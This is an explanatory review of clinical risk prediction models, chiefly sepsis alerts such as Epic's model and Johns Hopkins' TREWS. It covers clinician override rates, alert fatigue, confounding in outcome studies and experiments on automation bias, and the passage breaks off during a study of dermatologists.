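# Overriding clinical risk predictions, and what risk labels do to patients

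## Risk flags, overrides and labels: the basic terms

A clinical risk prediction estimates, from a patient's data, the probability that something will happen to that patient or has already happened unnoticed. Hospitals, clinics and health agencies use these estimates to identify people likely to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), miss an appointment, attempt suicide, misuse opioids or die within some period. The formula or program that produces the estimate is called a prediction model. Some models are short sums of points that a nurse could do on paper, while others are machine-learning programs that developers fit to the records of many thousands of past patients. Most US hospitals now run prediction models inside the electronic health record, the software in which staff read and write patients' charts.

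Usually a nurse, doctor or clerk sees the model's result and decides whether to act on it. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes this as a change in the clinician's job from making decisions to reviewing a machine's output. It warns that this assumes people will review effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. A reviewer overrides the system by deciding not to follow its recommendation, or by acting even though it raised no flag.

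### From patient data to the record

Duke University Health System in North Carolina runs two early warning scores, which estimate whether a patient on an ordinary ward will soon need intensive care or die, typically within 12 to 48 hours. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two differ. Comparing them shows most of the steps between a patient's data and a decision.

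The older model, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), adds up points for seven measurements, mainly vital signs, and the nurse can see how many points each contributed. The newer one, which Duke built itself, uses machine learning on more than 40 variables, and users can't tell from the screen how much each variable affected the result. Both models produce a risk score, a number for each patient. The system marks, or flags, any patient whose score is above a chosen threshold. Duke's developers set the boundaries between their green, yellow and red categories by deciding how many deteriorating patients they wanted to catch and how many false alarms they would accept. Those decisions determine much of the reviewer's workload in advance.

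NEWS sent alerts continuously to the staff nurses caring for each patient. The Duke score shows a colour to charge nurses, who oversee the other nurses on a ward, and only around the 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. shift changes.

The clearest account of what happens after a flag concerns an alert based on a fixed rule rather than a prediction model. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a warning that appeared when primary-care doctors opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. Doctors had to accept, defer or override the alert before they could continue. If they accepted, ready-made orders for a drug and a blood test went into a basket, where they still had to sign, hold or cancel them. To defer, they chose "remind me next visit". To override, they had to give a reason, which went into the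 record. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred 14.6%. Their most common reason for overriding was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement.

Whether a doctor accepted or overrode an alert doesn't reliably show what the doctor did next. Doctors who accepted went on to sign only about a third of the orders. Doctors who overrode were often still influenced by the alert. Those who saw the alerts placed orders in line with the recommendation more often than doctors in the comparison group, who didn't see them (49.9% against 34.6%), and their patients' blood pressure improved more. The override rate, which is the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, would on its own have made the alert look ineffective.

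### Who sees the flag, and in what form

Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, reviewed how hospitals had used prediction models and found that the most common alert was the interruptive alert, a window that the user must answer before continuing. It gets attention but interrupts whatever the user was doing. A dashboard displays scores for staff to check when they like, so it interrupts nobody but is easy to forget. A worklist gathers the patients whose scores are above the threshold, sometimes in order of risk, for a team to work through. One hospital's pharmacists used such a list to find patients at risk of harm from their drugs. Some systems attach suggested orders to the flag, and others page several people at once to meet at the bedside.

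The reviewer may be a physician, a nurse, a pharmacist or a case manager (who arranges care after discharge). Booking staff often review predictions of missed appointments. Reviewers differ in what they know about the patient and what they have the authority to do.

Duke's interruptive NEWS alert fired 175,357 times, more than 100 times in 24 hours for some patients, and frontline nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. Amusa and colleagues report no effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. According to Sperber and colleagues, nurses said that they did not understand how the score worked or what to do with it, and that alerts they had not accepted kept firing for the same patient. Duke's main hospital eventually replaced NEWS with its own model.

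Sometimes staff can't act on a worklist. Duke also used a model of readmission risk, and case managers went through the resulting list. Amusa and colleagues report that they could offer an intervention for only about a quarter of the flagged discharges, because resources were short and there was often no clear action to take. It would be odd to count the other three-quarters as disagreements with the model.

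### Counting right and wrong flags

In an invented example, a hospital admits 10,000 patients, and 400 of them develop sepsis. Its model flags 240 of those 400, so its sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom the model flags) is 60%. The model also flags 960 of the 9,600 patients who do not develop sepsis, so its false-positive rate (the share of patients without the event whom the model flags) is 10%. Staff receive 1,200 flags, of which 240 are right, so the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have or will have the event) is 20%.

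A model that wrongly flags only one in ten of the patients without sepsis is therefore wrong in four flags out of five. The reason is that patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 24 to 1. In general, where prevalence is the share of all patients who have the event:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

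With the numbers above, this is 0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.096), or 0.20. With the same model, the value would fall to about 6% in a hospital where only 1% of patients develop sepsis. Raising the threshold makes a larger share of flags correct, but it also misses more septic patients. If a stricter threshold caught 45% of cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the other patients, 32% of flags would be right, and the number of septic patients with no flag would rise from 160 to 220.

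Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that some studies divide false alarms by all alerts and others divide them by all patients without the event. For the invented hospital, the first method gives a "false alarm rate" of 80% and the second gives 10%, so it is worth checking which denominator a study uses.

A reviewer who judged every flag correctly would dismiss the 960 wrong ones and act on the 240 right ones, for an override rate of 80%. A tired reviewer who dismissed 80% of the flags without reading them would have the same override rate, but if those dismissals were random, they would include about 192 of the 240 true cases.

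| Reviewer | Override rate | Septic patients acted on | Septic patients dismissed | Patients without sepsis acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every flag | 0% | 240 | 0 | 960 |
| Judges every flag correctly | 80% | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismisses 80% at random | 80% | 48 | 192 | 192 |

The last two reviewers have the same override rate and opposite results. A low rate isn't reassuring either, because someone who dismissed only 20% of these flags would act on at least 720 patients who did not have sepsis. The ideal override rate is one minus the positive predictive value, but even a reviewer with exactly that rate may have dismissed the wrong patients.

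### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of examining the evidence oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission errors, in which the clinician acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. At the invented hospital, treating one of the 960 flagged patients without sepsis because of the flag would be a commission error. Overlooking one of the 160 unflagged patients with sepsis because there was no flag would be an omission error. Reviewing flags more carefully would not help those 160, because they have no flags to review.

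Omission errors may be harder to guard against. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine indicates that a case is normal. In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software. AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, especially one that is usually right.

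The opposite error is to ignore correct advice, as the random reviewer does with 192 septic patients. Pressing staff to accept more flags will catch some of these patients, but it will also produce more commission errors unless staff can tell correct flags from false ones.

### Override rates and alert fatigue before prediction models

Most of what researchers know about overrides comes from older, rule-based alerts, mainly warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact or a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025),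 a later meta-analysis of drug-interaction alerts, put the pooled rate at 79.8%, but it is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

The usual explanation is alert fatigue. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* reproduces van der Sijs's definition of it as a mental state that arises when alerts take up too much time and energy, so that people wrongly override relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. Whether an override was wrong can't be determined from an override rate alone, so researchers have to review the charts. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, pharmacists and physicians compared overrides with guidelines and with what was known about the patient, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. For drug interactions alone, the range was 0% to 95%. Raters within a study mostly agreed, so much of that spread probably reflects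 differences between hospitals, alert designs and criteria.

One of those chart reviews, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, sampled 496 overridden interaction alerts from the 62 primary-care prescribers with the highest override rates. Even in this group, the researchers considered 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. Some of the other overrides put patients at risk of dangerous falls in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

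Clinicians dismiss alerts for many ordinary reasons. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages, known exceptions, bad timing and justified clinical decisions, and warns against assuming that an override means fatigue or unsafe care. Timing is a recurring complaint. One doctor in the blood-pressure trial wrote in the comment box, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA, or best practice advisory, is an alert in the Epic record system). Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a chart for another purpose.

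Alert fatigue has proved hard to explain and measure. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible mechanisms using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. If clinicians were overloaded, they should be less likely to accept alerts as the number rose. If they were becoming desensitised, their response to a new alert should decline over the months. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower with each additional reminder per patient visit, and lower still when reminders about the same patient were repeated, which fits overload. The researchers found no sign of desensitisation in the six newly launched reminders they could follow. The study was observational, so it can't prove that cutting reminders would raise acceptance, but it suggests starting with the repeats.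 Nine years later, Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure alert fatigue, which it did by counting alerts. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, an idea that still needs testing.

These results only partly apply to prediction models. When a doctor overrides a drug interaction warning because the patient has taken both drugs for years, that fact is enough to justify the override. A flag for a future event is harder to check. A reviewer may dismiss it because the patient's blood tests look normal, without knowing whether the model already used those tests.

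### Score, flag and label

Staff often use "high risk" for three different things: a score, a flag and a label. A risk score estimates a probability. If a well-calibrated model gives a patient a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 in 100 patients with that score will develop it, so one patient who stays well does not prove the score wrong. A flag prompts a particular staff member to act at a particular time, and it stops mattering once that person has dealt with it or the time has passed. A risk label describes a person. It can stay in the chart long after the decision it was made for, and be read by people who never saw the score, the threshold or the reviewer's reasons for disagreeing.

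An override dismisses the flag, but the label may stay, depending on how the record system works and whether anyone removes it. For sepsis this may matter little, because it becomes clear within days whether the patient has it. But if the invented model had predicted violence or drug misuse with the same accuracy, four in five of the people it labelled would be labelled wrongly, and the next clinician might be suspicious of them. Stigma is the lowered regard or worse treatment that follows from a label, whether it comes from others or from the labelled person. A label can also be a self-fulfilling prediction, meaning that it helps to bring about what it predicts. For example, if doctors withdraw treatment because a model gives a patient little chance of survival, the death that follows will look like a correct prediction. Labels can also help patients, who may get a phone call, a lift to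 the clinic or an earlier conversation about the care they want.

So a model's accuracy and its users' override rate leave out most of what matters. They don't show whether the reviewer had enough information, time and authority to judge the flag and disagree with it, or how the label affected the patient.

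## Sepsis alerts that clinicians confirm or dismiss

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million US adults develop sepsis each year and about 350,000 die, according to *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024). The early signs of sepsis resemble those of many other illnesses. The standard test, which grows bacteria from a blood sample, is slow and misses many infections, so doctors have to start treatment on suspicion. Researchers have linked each hour of delay in treatment to a higher risk of death, and the US government's quality measure for sepsis care, SEP-1, sets strict time limits for antibiotics, blood tests and fluids.

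Treating everyone who might have sepsis would also do harm. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes critics' worry that strict rules push doctors into giving unnecessary antibiotics, or large volumes of fluid to patients whose hearts and lungs can't cope with it. This is why an early alert that a clinician checks before acting is appealing.

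The start of sepsis is hard to pinpoint, which complicates every attempt to test these alerts. Nguyen and colleagues cite a comparison at three hospitals in which people reviewing the same charts agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, an evaluation of one US health system's own model, reports that the model's accuracy and warning time both varied substantially with the definition of sepsis used.

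### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, one of the largest makers of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In the best-known test, in 2021, University of Michigan researchers compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

They measured discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's model scored 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, it flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Its positive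 predictive value was 12%. The model had the best chance of helping septic patients whom it flagged and whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, but only 183 of the 2,552 septic patients were in this group.

Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The first version of the tool also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so predictions based on those orders partly reflect what doctors already think. In an evaluation of 145,885 encounters elsewhere, the first version's median warning time was zero minutes.

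The model's results varied at other hospitals. TechTarget reports a meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health in which the model's average AUROC was 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

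In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It triggered the live alerts, while the first version ran silently so that the researchers could compare them.

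The new version performed better. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With the threshold set to detect 60% of septic patients, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. In the cases it detected, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a culture. Some of the gain may come from each health system having tuned the new version to its own patients.

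Despite these results, a hospital that copied another's threshold could get an alert that performs very differently, because catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. On Epic's advice, the researchers also discarded first-hour scores for patients who had no blood count yet. This removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases from the test, depending on the health system, and the alert could not have helped in those cases.

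Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if the patient's organs were failing and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A live alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics can therefore help make its own prediction count as correct. This effect was probably small, because the share of patients counted as septic didn't change noticeably after the new model went live.

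A preprint from three Boston-area hospitals avoids the problem because staff never saw the scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version without local adjustment on 31,951 hospitalisations. Using only the highest score from each hospitalisation, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they looked at the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

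The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse or doctor experiences, because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and the same patient can trigger repeated alerts. It also makes the model look somewhat worse than it is, because an alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false in this analysis, even though a doctor might have found it useful.

Hospitals can reduce the repetition by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend something similar. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, little better than chance. They think this happened because early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, so muting suppressed the well-timed alerts that would have followed. Hospitals that mute alerts should check how many of these later warnings they lose.

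### The TREWS review screen

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, D.C. adopted it. TREWS estimates the risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes and medical history. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the TREWS review page and reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who used the system at one of the hospitals.

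The alert appears only as an icon in the clinician's list of patients, so it doesn't interrupt their work. A nurse can look at it first and pass it on if the patient seems confused or shows signs of a new or worsening infection. The decision belongs to a provider, which here means a physician or someone with similar authority to diagnose and prescribe, such as a nurse practitioner.

Clicking the icon opens a page within the patient's chart. It lists the measurements the model used, with their values, and stars the most important ones. The system measures importance by replacing each value in turn with the average for all patients and calculating how much the predicted risk changes. The page also shows estimated probabilities of severe sepsis and death, and which sepsis treatments the patient has or hasn't had.

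The provider can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. Treatment orders, which only a provider can place, are in another part of the page. Confirming records the provider's opinion about the diagnosis, but the patient benefits only if treatment follows. A provider can also treat the patient without opening the page, and the system then has no record of a review.

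On the alert page, clinicians judge whether the patient has sepsis now, not whether it will develop later. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert, which delays the warning. Henry and colleagues think this helped clinicians trust the system because they could verify its alerts at the bedside.

The explanations seem to have mattered less. None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the model, and they didn't think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They had little time to study the starred measurements. They trusted the system because they had watched it work on different patients or because colleagues recommended it. Some wanted to know whether the developers had tested it on patients like their own. One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it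 can't see," and the clinicians still relied on what they could see at the bedside.

### How many alerts clinicians confirmed

A companion analysis covered 469,419 encounters at the five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS flagged 31,591 of them and caught 82% of the patients whom the researchers later classified as septic. Providers recorded a judgement on 89% of the flagged patients, 73% within three hours. By comparison, Henry and colleagues say that users of most systems respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff to handle the alerts.

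Providers confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so their override rate was 62%. The researchers later classified which patients met a definition of sepsis. About half of the patients whom providers confirmed met it (5,388 of 10,644), compared with about 27% of all the patients they evaluated. Human review therefore removed many false alarms. Of the patients whom providers did not confirm, about seven in eight did not have sepsis by this definition. But providers confirmed only 71% of the septic patients they evaluated, missing about 2,200.

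Some of those 2,200 decisions may have been right when providers made them, because the patients may have developed sepsis later. The classification relied partly on orders that indicated a suspected infection, so a provider's actions could affect whether a patient counted as septic.

The 1,965 providers who recorded judgements varied in how quickly they responded. When the patient had sepsis, providers in the emergency department were 22% more likely than those on the wards to evaluate an alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between the patients and working conditions. Providers who had recently dealt with another TREWS alert were also 22% more likely to respond in that time. Providers responded faster during the day shift, and were less likely to respond in time if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. The last finding fits the overload that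 Ancker and colleagues found in primary care.

### Does confirming an alert save lives?

In the main study of patient outcomes, Adams and colleagues (2022) reported that TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours with the rest, whose alerts were confirmed later, dismissed or never evaluated. After adjustment for differences between the groups, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients with early confirmation.

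The study doesn't show that the alerts improved outcomes, though other writers often describe its result as an effect of the alert. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, states that acting on alerts within three hours reduced mortality by 3.3 points and treats the study as evidence that such alerts improve outcomes. But all the patients compared had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without one. Patients also weren't randomly assigned to early or late confirmation. Providers decided whom to confirm, and their reasons may be related to who was going to survive.

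An invented example shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose that TREWS flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. The diagnosis is straightforward in 700 of them, and 10% of these die. The other 300 have several serious problems at once, which hide the sepsis, and 25% of them die. Suppose also that early confirmation has no effect on survival. Providers recognise the straightforward cases more easily, so they confirm 80% of them within three hours, compared with 40% of the complicated ones.

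| Patients | Confirmed within three hours | Deaths | Not confirmed within three hours | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 straightforward cases | 560 | 56 | 140 | 14 |
| 300 complicated cases | 120 | 30 | 180 | 45 |
| All 1,000 | 680 | 86 (12.6%) | 320 | 59 (18.4%) |

Mortality is nearly six percentage points lower in the confirmed group, even though confirming the alert had no effect on it. The difference is due to confounding, in which a third factor, here the complexity of the case, influences both the confirmation and the outcome. If researchers knew which cases were complex, they could compare patients with similarly complex cases, and the difference would disappear. If the records captured complexity only partly, some of the difference would remain.

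The companion analysis suggests that something like this happened at the Johns Hopkins hospitals. Among septic patients who later received a substantial course of antibiotics, providers were more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient was severely ill or lacked key symptoms of sepsis. Severely ill patients are more likely to die whether the provider confirms or dismisses the alert.

Workload is another possible confounder. A doctor with too many patients may confirm an alert late, and those patients may also wait longer for antibiotics and get less attention from nurses. Providers were more likely to dismiss alerts about septic patients in the evening and at night, and the researchers suggested that workload might be one reason. They had only indirect measures of workload, such as the number of new admissions and recent alerts.

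The definition of sepsis may also have biased the comparison. When a provider confirms an alert on a mildly ill patient and orders cultures and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet that definition. A similar patient whose alert is dismissed may recover without such orders and never enter the analysis. Patients who got worse would then be overrepresented among the dismissed patients in the analysis.

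Adams and colleagues tried to make the groups comparable by adjusting for how the patients presented and how ill they were, and by leaving out patients who had received antibiotics before the alert, since an alert could hardly speed up treatment that had already begun. The companion analysis also adjusted for chronic illness, symptoms, the time of day, the volume of alerts and the provider's experience with the system. These steps remove the most obvious differences between the groups, but not those that nobody recorded, such as how unwell a patient looked.

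Some errors could instead make the effect look smaller than it is. Providers who treated a patient promptly without opening the TREWS page would count as not having confirmed the alert, and their patients' better outcomes would narrow the gap between the two groups. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 3.3 points, though the evidence on which patients' alerts were dismissed suggests that comparisons like this are more likely to overstate the benefit of early confirmation.

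The antibiotic times have a similar weakness. In the companion analysis, patients whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner than patients whose alert was dismissed or went unanswered. But a doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert doesn't think the patient has sepsis, and so doesn't order antibiotics for it. The fairer comparison is between patients whose alert a physician evaluated in time, whether they confirmed or dismissed it, and patients whose alert nobody evaluated in time. That difference was 1.12 hours. It is still an association, but it makes a real benefit plausible.

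Johns Hopkins University and two of the researchers behind TREWS are entitled to revenue under a licence agreement with Bayesian Health, a company that one of the two researchers founded. This is a good reason to want an independent trial, though it doesn't invalidate the results.

### Why clinicians dismiss sepsis alerts

Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses at a Chicago hospital that used the first version of Epic's model. The clinicians dismissed alerts when the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis, when the alert contradicted their own assessment, when they were not on the team responsible for the patient, or when it interrupted something urgent. They found alerts of little use after operations, when they expected them anyway.

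If the team is already investigating or treating sepsis, the alert adds nothing and dismissing it is sound. The fault is in the alert's timing, which staff training won't correct. Someone outside the patient's team also has good reason to leave the decision to that team, as long as the alert reaches them. Dismissing an alert because the patient has just had surgery is less clearly sound. Most such alerts may be false, but surgical patients do get infections, and clinicians who routinely dismiss these alerts would dismiss the true ones too.

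Clinicians interrupted by an alert often have good reason to postpone it, but little reason to dismiss it. A doctor handling an emergency can't stop to consider another patient's laboratory results. TREWS allows for this with its pause button and silent icon. The Chicago clinicians could not reopen Epic's alert screen once they had closed it, so they effectively lost any alert they meant to come back to. They also complained that the screen didn't make clear why the alert had fired, which made it hard for nurses to discuss it with doctors.

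Disagreement with the alert is the hardest reason to judge, because the review exists to let clinicians disagree. Based on the TREWS figures, clinicians seem to be usually right when they disagree, but they tended to dismiss alerts for septic patients who lacked the usual symptoms or had severe illness that could hide the infection. A second opinion from the model might be most useful for these patients, but clinicians are also least likely to be persuaded by it. Some of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed said they would act before symptoms were apparent if they had evidence from a clinical trial, or if they had seen an alert dismissed and the patient later diagnosed with sepsis. Hospitals could provide the second kind of evidence fairly easily by telling providers what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed.

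### What trials can settle

Randomised trials provide little evidence on these models, given how many hospitals use them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of systems for emergency care, included 11 studies, but only three measured care or patient outcomes after the alerts went live. One was the TREWS study, and another compared a hospital before and after it introduced an alert. The third was a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, in which researchers randomised groups of patients instead of individuals. In the group with machine-learning alerts, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% with standard care. Three hours after arrival, the difference was about 5.5 percentage points.

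This is better evidence than the TREWS comparison that an alert can speed up treatment, because the alert was assigned at random. But the gain was modest, with an extra 8% of patients receiving antibiotics within the hour, and faster treatment doesn't by itself show that the alert reduces deaths.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that across 18 studies the risk of death was 19% lower where hospitals had an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Admissions to intensive care did not clearly differ. The reviewers describe the result as an association. Hospitals often introduce an alert together with staff training and new treatment procedures, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute the effects of all three to the alert.

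Even a large randomised trial of an alert would not settle whether confirming alerts helps patients. It would compare patients whose clinicians received alerts with patients whose clinicians did not, which tests the model, screen, staff and treatment together. It could show that this combination saves lives, but not that providers should have overridden fewer than the 62% of alerts they did. Researchers can't ethically tell doctors to confirm or dismiss alerts at random, but they could randomise how alerts reach them. For example, a nurse could telephone the doctor about a randomly chosen half of the alerts, while the rest appear only as icons. If more of the telephoned alerts were reviewed promptly and fewer of those patients died, the prompt review would be the likely reason. In Duke's Sepsis Watch programme, rapid-response nurses already review the model's output and contact doctors. Nguyen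 and colleagues report that patients received antibiotics sooner after the programme began, but their study was not a trial of this kind.

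## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong predictions

To test whether clinicians follow wrong predictions, researchers use written cases, X-rays or photographs from past patients rather than patients on a ward, so that nobody's treatment depends on the answer. In the usual experiment, clinicians judge cases whose correct answers the researchers already know. Some cases come with no advice, some with correct advice, and some with deliberately wrong advice. Researchers then compare clinicians' accuracy without advice to their accuracy with each kind of advice, which shows how much correct advice helps and how much wrong advice harms.

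A model can mislead its users and still improve their decisions overall. Suppose, in an invented example, that clinicians judge 70% of cases correctly without advice, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. If the model is right in a share p of cases, then:

accuracy with the model = 85% × p + 50% × (1 − p)

This is higher than 70% whenever p is above 20/35, or about 57%. A model that was right 80% of the time would raise the clinicians' accuracy to 78%, although its errors would still mislead them. The formula counts all errors equally, though they are rarely equally serious.

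Many experiments leave out cases without advice. In the invented example, such an experiment would show a 35-point gap between correct and wrong advice. Wrong advice accounts for only 20 of those points and correct advice for the other 15, but a reader could easily attribute all 35 to the wrong advice.

### Early results with mammograms and chest X-rays

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They were also shown a suggested category for each image. The researchers had written these suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the radiologists would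 trust the system, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggested category was correct and for 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists chose correctly for 81.3% and 24.8%, and very experienced ones for 82.3% and 45.5%, so even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how the radiologists performed without a suggestion, so part of the drop may come from losing the help of a correct one.

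A larger trial from 2023 did include cases without advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. Without advice, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points.

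Both experiments tested commission errors. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The test contained far more AI errors than a screening service would normally have, so the size of the effect may not carry over to practice. But the result supports the worry that staff look less carefully when no flag appears.

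### Physicians and planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in text), including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

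Physicians given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the group given unchanged recommendations and 76.1% in the other group.

The 14-point average probably understates the effect of each planted error. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the errors did not affect scores on the other half, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by an average of about 28 points. The 14-point average also includes physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

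Training didn't fully protect these physicians from bad advice. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians wrote poor prompts and that others rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but they didn't test either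 explanation.

### Dermatologists who kept their first answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured this kind of under-reliance. They asked 223 dermatologists, mostly recruited through a German professional association, to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant. The dermatologists gave a first answer, saw AI advice that was sometimes wrong, and then gave a final answer.

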